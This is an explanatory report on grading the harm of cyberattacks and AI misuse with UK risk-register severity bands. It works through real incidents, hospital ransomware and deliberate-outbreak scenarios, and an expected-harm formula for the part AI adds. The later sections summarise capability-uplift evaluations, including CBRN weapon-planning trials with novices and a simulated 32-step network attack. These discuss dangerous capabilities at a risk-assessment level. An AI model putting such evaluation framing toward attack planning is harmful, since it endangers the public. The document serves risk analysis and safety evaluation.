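The UK government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* plotted all cyberattacks as one risk. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*, the register classed them as "minor", with less than 12 hours' disruption to essential services and costs in the tens of millions of pounds. In 2023 the government rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as "moderate", or level 3.

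The grade probably rose by only one, from 2 to 3. "Minor" means 1 on the 2023 scale, but in the 2020 register's examples it described public reaction at the second-lowest level, and "limited" described the lowest. The government swapped the two words in 2023. A cost in the tens of millions also belongs to the second level.

Part of the rise may come from a change in method. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023), officials had added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services and updated others, including the one for disruption to education. An attack that shut down government computers could therefore score higher in 2023 even if officials expected the same damage.

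The 3 was also an average for several very different attacks, which The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks* describes. An attack on the gas network could take about three months to repair and kill people who couldn't heat their homes. An attack on a nuclear plant's computers might force a controlled shutdown, with no release of radiation. An attack on the electricity network could cause a national power failure, which scores 5 when the register lists it separately. If seven attacks averaged exactly 3 and one was a 5, the other six would average about 2.7.

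The entries added in 2026 for attacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems also score 3. The UK government said it added the water entry because of reported attacks on the sector, and the entries on data because of growing dependence on vulnerable technology. In the data scenario, according to Infosecurity Magazine, attackers break into one or more data centres that many companies share. Services take days or weeks to recover, and restoring the information could take years.

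The register now has a separate entry for national disruption to data infrastructure. That entry and the one for widespread digital failures both score 4. The scores are probably higher because the disruption spreads further. A faulty update can reach computers across the country at once, while the attack scenario may involve a single data centre. The grade for AI misuse may therefore depend more on how many systems an attacker can reach than on the attacker's skill or motive.

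The grade also depends on who is at risk. NHS England's *Risk management* explains that the health service's own register rates a cyber incident above a pandemic for both likelihood and impact, whereas the national register gives the pandemic the higher impact. The ratings differ because the national register considers the whole country, while NHS England considers its own organisation and takes into account its existing preparations for a pandemic. A company that grades the misuse of its AI model should state whose losses it is counting and whether it has allowed for existing safeguards.

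### Three incidents on the UK scale

Real incidents show how much the choice of indicator matters:

| Incident | Deaths | Cost | Essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | None confirmed: 0 | £92 million: 2 | Health care: between 1 and 4 |
| Global IT outage, 2024 | None confirmed: 0 | $5.4 billion: 4 | Air travel, health care and others: no full set of public bands |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | None: 0 | £1.9 billion: 4 | None directly: 0 |

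WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The Record reports that it disrupted at least 34% of health service trusts in England, led to thousands of cancelled appointments and cost the health service an estimated £92 million.

The attack's score for health care depends on what counts as losing the service. If everyone served by a third of the country's hospitals had lost all care for one day, the loss would be about 33 days per 100 people, between the government's examples for levels 3 and 4. But most of the affected hospitals kept treating patients. If the loss is counted as 20,000 people each waiting an extra two weeks for an appointment, it would be about 0.4 days per 100 people, just above the example for level 1.

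The IT outage came from a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack. Allianz's *Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) includes an estimate that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, lost $5.4 billion. That is about £4.2 billion, which would be a 4 on the UK scale, although most of the loss fell outside Britain. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and public services, so the worldwide loss was higher.

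Hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks from September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that classifies cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. That loss also scores a 4 for cost, one grade above the government's rating for attacks on water companies and data centres. But carmaking is not an essential service, and the 2023 register had no scenario for an attack on a manufacturer.

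A threshold for deaths alone is a poor way to decide which cyberattacks matter, because all three incidents would score 0 on deaths. Grading only by effects on essential services would capture WannaCry but miss the Jaguar Land Rover attack, and grading only by cost would place WannaCry two grades below Jaguar Land Rover.

### Deaths that come later

Cyberattacks on hospitals can kill people, but the deaths may be hard to count. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests, affected thousands of procedures and appointments across six health service trusts, according to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The following year, a London hospital trust said a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

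The UK's indicator covers deaths "directly attributable to the incident", and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether this one qualifies. They would find it even harder to judge the death of a patient three years after a cancelled scan left their cancer undetected. The 2023 register warns that harm of this kind increases over time, as conditions worsen and backlogs last for years.

A rule for these cases would need to set how long after an attack assessors keep counting deaths, and how large a part the attack must have played in a death for it to count. Suppose an attack delays treatment for 10,000 patients and raises each one's risk of dying within five years by 0.5 percentage points. It would cause about 50 extra deaths, a 3 on the UK scale, even if no doctor could say which patients would otherwise have lived. Counting only deaths that doctors can link to the attack might give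 a 0.

### Measuring lost services

For attacks like these, an assessor can count how many people lose a service and for how long. If an attack cut off mobile service for five million people for two days, the loss would be 10 million person-days. The assessor could check both figures against the network's records, without guessing how many people died because they could not call an ambulance.

European Union rules adopted in 2024 use a similar approach for electricity. Assessors judge the possible effects of a cyberattack partly by the electricity demand left unmet, the generating capacity lost, and the length of an outage together with the number of customers affected. Engineers already measure these quantities, so two assessors with the same scenario should get similar results. But the measures suit only one industry, so an assessor can't use them to tell whether an attack that cuts off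 500 megawatts is worse than the cancellation of 5,000 operations.

The United States has a broader list of 55 "national critical functions", which its cybersecurity agency, CISA, identified in 2019. These are activities whose failure would badly weaken the country's security, economy or public health, and they include supplying water, providing medical care, settling payments and conducting elections. An attack on any of the companies or systems that support a function can cause it to fail, so the list helps assessors trace the effects of an attack beyond its immediate victim.

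CISA's list usefully includes elections, since interference with them may kill nobody and cost little. The UK added interference in democratic processes to its register in 2026, with examples such as attacks on election systems and leaks of hacked information. The public bands for deaths, casualties and cost would miss most of this harm. However, CISA's list does not rate the severity of disruptions, so an assessor would have to add bands for each function.

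Most attacks slow a service without stopping it, and measures of lost service can also overstate the harm this causes. A hospital working at 90% of its usual rate for ten days loses as much care as one that closes for a full day, but its staff can avoid much of the harm by postponing the least urgent cases. Multiplying people by time also hides the difference between a short outage for many people and a long one for a few. A threat model should therefore give the number of people affected, the duration and the share of the service lost, as well as the total.

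Some cyberattacks do harm without interrupting a service. A thief who copied the medical records of ten million people would cause no loss of health care, so the attack would score 0 on a scale of lost services. Changing the blood types in those records could be far more dangerous than deleting the records, because doctors would notice missing records but might trust false ones. A scale for AI-assisted cyberattacks would need separate entries for stolen and corrupted data.

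### Many small crimes

The average significant cyberattack on a British business costs almost £195,000, according to the UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025). This is less than a fifth of £1 million, where the lowest cost band presumably starts. But the same research puts the national total at £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of economic output, which belongs in the top band. The two figures imply about 75,000 significant attacks a year.

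Fraud follows the same pattern. The UK government cites an estimate of 3.9 million fraud offences in the year to June 2024. Hardly any of these would have reached band 1 on its own, but an average loss of £260 would have brought the total to just over £1 billion, which is band 4 on the cost scale. An average loss of £2,600 would have put the total in band 5.

These crimes matter for AI misuse because AI makes an offence easy to repeat. A person who once wrote 20 fraudulent messages a day can use a model to write thousands, each adapted to its target. A threat model that grades the harm from one message, or even to one victim, will always rate it as trivial. State laws that count only a single incident also leave out the cumulative harm.

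Abusive imagery is harder still to place on the scale, because money and deaths don't measure most of its harm. The UK government notes that people use generative AI to produce images of child sexual abuse. If assessors counted each psychologically harmed child as a casualty, one victim would score a 1 and more than 2,000 in a year would score a 5. This count would miss images that don't depict an identifiable child, which are also illegal to make in the UK, but counting images instead would be misleading because one offender could generate thousands in a day.

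Registers sometimes capture slow harms only when they kill several people at once. In October 2019, 39 Vietnamese people died in a refrigerated lorry found in Essex, a toll that scores 2 on the scale for deaths. The UK government reported in its 2020 register that officials received referrals for 10,627 possible victims of modern slavery in 2019. This exploitation affected far more people than the lorry deaths, but it was not a recognisable event with a date and a place.

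### Why the UK separated chronic risks

The 2020 register included several long-running problems, such as organised crime and antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them. The government removed them in 2023 to make the register more useful to emergency planners. It argued that chronic risks mostly need policy changes, whereas a flood or an attack needs an emergency response.

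Antimicrobial resistance and organised crime left the register even though each does enough harm in a year to score 5. The UK government estimated that antimicrobial resistance kills 7,600 people in the UK every year, or about 21 a day, so a single day's deaths would score 2. Organised crime costs at least £37 billion a year. But neither has a start date or a moment when responders could declare the emergency over. The register also rates the chance that an event will happen in the next five years, which makes little sense for something that is already happening.

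The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 such risks, from climate change to shortages of skilled workers. The government decided that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that last for years and affect whole systems. For each risk, officials summarised the evidence, described how the risk might develop and mapped its connections to other risks, but they did not score it.

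This suits an organisation that wants to think about the future, and the document suggests workshops where people combine several risks and imagine what could follow. It is less useful for deciding what to do first, because it doesn't show whether the government thinks fraud is worse than animal disease, or how much worse AI would have to make either before officials changed their plans.

### What the analysis says about AI

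The chapter on AI focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It describes AI's likely benefits to productivity and a wide range of possible harms, including biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation and misuse by criminals. It warns that easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could help less skilled attackers.

A diagram links AI to other risks. For example, frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon, make cyberattacks more sophisticated, or make frauds more convincing or more numerous. The links show which threat models an assessor should write, but they have no numbers, so a link would look the same whether AI doubled the chance of an attack or raised it by 1%.

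Elsewhere the document is slightly more definite, citing the National Cyber Security Centre's 2024 judgement that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, though unevenly. It also notes that AI can help defenders find intruders and detect scams, so an assessor who counts only what attackers gain will overstate the change.

The technology department keeps a separate register for risks from AI. In his reply to the parliamentary question about losing control of AI, Jarvis said this register covers dangers to national security, defence, the economy and society, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not explain there how the department grades them.

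### AI as a factor in other risks

Defence Online (2026) describes the 2026 register as a response to threats including AI's effect on cyberattacks, which it says are becoming more sophisticated and more common. But the register treats AI as something that worsens other emergencies, and leaves each department to provide evidence of AI's effect.

There are good reasons not to list AI-assisted attacks separately from other attacks. Doing so could make planners count the same damage twice. Departments that understand water or electricity are also better placed than AI specialists to judge what would happen if a system failed.

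The published grades, however, can hide a large change. The register gives cyberattacks on infrastructure, as a group, a 5 to 25% chance over two years. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 24%, the risk would be four times as likely but stay in the same column of the chart, while a rise from 4% to 6% would move it up a column. Readers cannot tell what part AI played in either case unless departments publish their evidence about it.

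The arrangement also has no obvious place for spread-out harm that AI makes worse. The register covers single emergencies, so it leaves out everyday fraud. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers fraud but does not grade it. If AI doubled the country's losses from fraud over three years, no score in either document would have to change.

### Counting harm by the year

One remedy is to grade a year's total harm, much as the US assessment calculated yearly losses from floods. An assessor would look up the yearly total on the cost scale and could then compare AI-assisted fraud with a single large cyberattack, at least in financial terms.

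Yearly totals, however, make ordinary crime look catastrophic. Organised crime and cyberattacks on businesses each cost the UK more than £10 billion a year, so both would score 5. Many of these crimes involve telephones or email, so by this measure a company that sold either would be contributing to a catastrophe. A grade that applied to every common tool would not help decide which AI models need stronger safeguards.

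Counting only the harm that AI adds would avoid this. Suppose that criminals used AI in 390,000 frauds in a year and took £1,000 from each victim, for a total of £390 million, which scores a 3. If they would have taken £350 million from the same people without AI, the added harm is £40 million, which scores a 2. The added harm is what matters for a decision about the model, but calculating it requires an estimate of what criminals would have done without AI. Police would also need to find out whether the offender used AI, which victims often cannot tell them.

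Relative thresholds, like those health agencies use for influenza, need less information about individual crimes. But if AI-assisted fraud grew by 10% a year, no single year might look unusual, so a company should report the total as well as the change.

The score also depends on the period over which assessors count the harm. A crime that costs £300 million a year scores 3 if they count one year, but 4 if they count four years, because the total is then £1.2 billion. Assessors should therefore use the same period for every harm they compare. A year is a reasonable choice because governments already publish crime figures and accounts annually, though a company may need to check the figures every month for a fast-growing kind of misuse.

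A company can limit fraud after release but has to prevent a mass poisoning before the first attempt, so yearly grades and single-event grades support different decisions. The company should label each grade "per event" or "per year" and avoid adding the two kinds together.

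## How would an AI misuse scenario be scored on a borrowed scale?

The UK bands can grade AI misuse scenarios, but the grade varies much more between low and high estimates for some scenarios than for others. An attack that disables the computers of 20 hospitals gets a 3 for deaths whether the estimate is low, best or high, while a deliberate disease outbreak could get anything from a 2 to a 5. Neither grade depends on whether the attacker used AI, so a company deciding what to do about a model also has to work out how much of the harm the model would add.

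### An attack on hospital computers

Suppose attackers disable the computers of 20 UK hospitals on the same day. Each hospital has 500 inpatients and serves 335,000 people, so the attack affects 10,000 inpatients and about a tenth of the UK's population. The hospitals stay open and take three weeks to recover.

The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mostly for older people, to study ransomware attacks on hospitals. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38% among patients already admitted when an attack began. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, quotes the normal rate as roughly 3 deaths per 100 hospitalised Medicare patients.

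At that rate, 300 of the 10,000 inpatients would die anyway, and a 36% increase would add 108 deaths. Many British inpatients are younger than Medicare patients, so the low estimate assumes the attack endangers only half of the 10,000 and raises their death rate by 34%, which adds 51 deaths. The high estimate uses the largest increase ThreatDown reports, 1.87 percentage points, which adds 187 deaths.

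No published cost fits this scenario well. The WannaCry attack cost the health service an estimated £92 million, and the table applies the tenfold margin of error that the US Department of Homeland Security accepted in 2011.

For lost care, the US study found that hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. The low estimate is a 17% loss for one week. The best estimate is a loss that starts at 20% and halves each week, and the high estimate is a 24% loss for all three weeks.

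| | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths | 51: band 3 | 108: band 3 | 187: band 3 |
| Cost | £9 million: band 1 | £92 million: band 2 | £920 million: band 3 |
| Days of care lost per 100 people in the country | 12: level 3 | 25: level 3 | 50: level 3 or 4 |

The grade depends most on the number of hospitals attacked. At 5.4 extra deaths per hospital, an attack on one hospital would score 1 for deaths, five would score 2, and 40 would score 4. The low and high estimates of deaths differ almost fourfold but fall in the same band. An attack on 20 hospitals at once would also be far beyond past experience. ThreatDown quotes an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

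The score for deaths also depends on which deaths assessors count. If they counted only deaths that doctors could link to the attack, that score might fall to 1 or 0, though lost care would still score at least 3.

The table also leaves out nearby hospitals. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases. Since some people got care elsewhere, the table may overstate the care lost. But delays at the neighbouring hospitals could kill people, and 14 more deaths would move the high estimate into band 4.

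### A deliberate disease outbreak

Suppose someone deliberately starts an outbreak of a contagious disease in the UK. There are too few modern precedents to give typical figures, so the estimates are based on government scenarios for natural outbreaks. The middle case is UKHSA's scenario in which 2,000 people catch a disease and 500 die before officials control it. For the low case, we assume the same disease infects only 50 people and kills 12. The high case is the register's pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths.

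| | Low | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 12: band 2 | 500: band 4 | 840,000: band 5 |
| Cost | £250 million: band 3 | Tens of billions of pounds: band 5 | £1.9 trillion for the deaths alone: band 5 |
| Days of care lost per 100 people in the country | 0.7: level 1 | Not estimated: level 5 | 3,000: level 5 |

The middle scores for cost and services come from the UK's internal assessment, which scored an outbreak with the same numbers of cases and deaths as 5 on both. The low cost estimate is £250 million, a fortieth of £10 billion, because there are a fortieth as many cases. That may be too low, since a frightened public might stay at home even if few people were ill. The low estimate for lost care assumes that one hospital cancels a fifth of its work for a week, and the high estimate assumes that every hospital cancels half its work for two months.

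Here the grade depends mainly on how many people each patient infects. Suppose the outbreak starts with ten people and a quarter of all patients die. If each patient infects 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases and 12 deaths, which is band 2. If each infects 1.5 others and officials stop the spread after ten rounds of infection, there are about 1,700 cases and 430 deaths, which is band 4. If each infects two others over the same ten rounds, more than 5,000 people die, which is band 5. Halving the share of patients who die would lower any of these grades by at most one band.

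The label "best estimate" overstates what is known about the middle column, because nobody knows how likely the other two are. A calculation of expected harm should use the average toll, which could be much higher. If one such outbreak in 100 became a pandemic on the government's scale and the rest killed 500 people each, the average would be about 8,900 deaths, which is 18 times the best estimate and one band higher.

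### The part that AI adds

Emergency services have to deal with the whole of an event, so registers grade all of it. An AI company that withholds a model prevents only the harm that people could not have done without the model:

added expected harm = (chance with AI × harm with AI) − (chance without AI × harm without AI)

Suppose that the attack on 20 hospitals has a 2% chance of happening each year without AI, and that AI raises the chance to 6% without making the attack any worse. AI then adds (6% − 2%) × 108, or about 4.3, expected deaths a year, but the attack scores 3 for deaths with or without AI.

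Suppose instead that the chance stays at 2%, but AI lets the attackers disable 60 hospitals. The death toll rises to 324, which is one band higher. The added harm is (2% × 324) − (2% × 108), which is again 4.3 deaths a year.

| | Without AI | AI raises the chance | AI raises the harm | AI raises both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Deaths per attack | 108 | 108 | 324 | 324 |
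| Band for deaths | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 19.4 |
| Added by AI | – | 4.3 | 4.3 | 17.3 |

An assessor who looked only at the impact grade would notice the larger attack and miss the more frequent one, although AI adds the same expected harm in both cases. The likelihood grade would rise for the more frequent attack, because its chance over the UK's two-year period moves up a band, from about 4% to 12%. But the grade would stay the same if the chance rose from 6% to 10% a year, which adds the same 4.3 expected deaths.

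Assessors should estimate the two effects together rather than add up separate estimates. As the last column of the table shows, together they add 17.3 deaths a year, twice the sum of the separate figures, because the extra attacks are also larger. If hospitals used AI to find weaknesses first and the chance fell from 2% to 1%, the result would be negative, with AI preventing about one expected death a year.

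### How researchers estimate the terms

The most detailed published attempt to fill in this formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which the research organisation SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For the terms without AI, the researchers used case studies and crime data, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. For the terms with AI, they asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular test problem. For the harm term, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tells experts to consider every way AI might increase the damage during an attack, such as by helping to extract a larger ransom.

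SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

The researchers compared human experts' estimates with a language model's on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's. A gap that large could move a yearly cost by a whole band on the UK scale.

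In seven of the nine scenarios, AI from late 2025 increased expected harm. It reduced expected harm in espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, but the researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the figures they started from. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also warn that experts who estimate an average may give too little weight to rare, very destructive attacks, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. An impact scale could show this as a probability for each band.

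The researchers expressed all harm in dollars, so their hospital victims count only through financial losses. On that measure, the attack on 20 hospitals scores 2, one band below its rating for deaths.

In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start from the total cost of cybercrime worldwide. They reviewed 27 estimates and put it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the total is $500 billion, AI would have to increase the cost of cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion a year, and by 0.2% to add $1 billion. They warn that nobody could detect such increases directly in the available data, so the AI share would be an estimate even after the event.

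Anterola and colleagues used the $500 billion figure to estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. They chose most of the inputs themselves, for illustration, and are confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion.

About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also make heavy use of AI. The central calculation leaves out this defence. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

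In the model, AI can increase the number of attacks and their chance of success, but the harm per successful attack stays fixed. The model can therefore represent more attacks that each hit 20 hospitals, but not an attack that hits 60 hospitals instead of 20. Keeping the harm fixed may be reasonable for phishing, but it leaves out the cases in which AI would move an attack into a higher severity band.

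Anterola and colleagues give no figure for biological attacks because sophisticated modern ones are so rare that there is no usable rate of attempts or success, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each of these quantities, but there is no record to check their estimates against.

### A trial with 153 novices

One experiment bears on a small part of the chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer 2025 trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

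This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the tasks, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

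To apply this to the formula, suppose that the deliberate outbreak has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year without AI, that it would kill 8,900 people on average, and that its chance depends entirely on laboratory skill. The expected toll without AI is 0.89 deaths a year. If AI made the outbreak 1.4 times as likely, it would add about 0.4 expected deaths a year. Across the trial's range, the effect could be anywhere from preventing 0.2 expected deaths a year to adding 1.4.

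The chance of an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so they did not measure whether anyone could carry out a whole project alone. They also could not measure how many people would try to cause an outbreak, or how many it would kill. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems. The trial is best read as a limit on how much those models helped novices with practical laboratory work.

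### From a band to a test

A severity band can guide testing once assessors work out what an attacker would have to do to reach it. GovAI, a research organisation, has done this for the US power grid. A July 2026 report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* concludes that, to count as catastrophic, a cyberattack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so a model that could only help someone repeat a past attack would fall far short of the threshold.

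The hospital scenario could become a test in the same way. Band 3 for deaths starts at 41, which at 5.4 deaths per hospital means disabling eight hospitals:

| Part of the criterion | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Harm band | Band 3, at least 41 deaths |
| Steps needed | Disable eight hospitals at once, for long enough to disrupt care |
| Help from the model | A team that can disable only one simulated hospital without the model can disable eight with it |

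To reach band 4, the team would have to disable 38 hospitals. A developer could therefore test for bands 3 and 4 with the same simulated hospitals, and a result of 8 to 37 disabled hospitals would show that the model had reached band 3 but not band 4.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used a similar approach at Amazon for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, which is band 3 on the UK's casualty scale. Participants, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject, wrote plans covering a required list of steps. Some used the model and others used only ordinary internet search. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

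The model counted as giving material help if it improved the plans by a statistically significant amount. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such help only for radiological weapons, although the model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert's in other fields. Comparing people with and without the model measures what AI adds, which checking the model's answers alone would not. But a better plan doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack, and the novices in the biology trial show how hard the practical work can be.

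Anterola and colleagues propose a cybersecurity test under which a model would need stronger safeguards if it could ever complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, even if it failed in most attempts. No model managed this before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. This rule is easy to check, but a developer can't use it to decide whether the likely harm is a 2 or a 5 on an impact scale.

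Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so testers should decide before they start how many attempts to make and what result would count.

A test for the highest band may not cover the lower ones. Anterola and colleagues point out that their proposed biological threshold concerns mass-casualty attacks, while California's law applies above 50 deaths.

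### Do bands give false precision?

A critic could say that these grades look more scientific than they are. The hospital attack's grade of 3 is based on American data about older patients and an invented number of hospitals. The outbreak's grade is based on even less. Readers who see the grades in a table may forget that they are guesses and treat them as measurements.

One alternative is to describe the risk in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds, with low confidence, a "realistic possibility" that AI-enabled coordination will increase each of the three terms of expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. This wording is suitably cautious, but it does not indicate how large the increase would be, so it cannot support a decision that depends on the amount of harm.

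SaferAI's researchers reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reply when the workings are public. Someone who thinks 20 hospitals is too many can put in five and get a 2 for deaths. Someone who thinks Anterola and colleagues underrate defenders can reduce the figure for common crimes and recalculate the total. Neither could do this if the only published result were a grade of "moderate".

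Ranges can be falsely precise too. SaferAI checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as one would hope. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so the width of some experts' ranges was a poor guide to how far their estimates were from the average. Even an assumption that is easy to find can be impossible to test. Hospital records can show whether ransomware raises the death rate, but no comparable records exist for deliberate outbreaks.

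How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a company acts on any scenario with more than 50 deaths, it would act on the hospital attack under all three estimates, though the lowest is only 51. The estimates for the outbreak run from 12 to 840,000 deaths, so the company would have to decide how much weight to give the larger outbreaks without knowing how likely they are.
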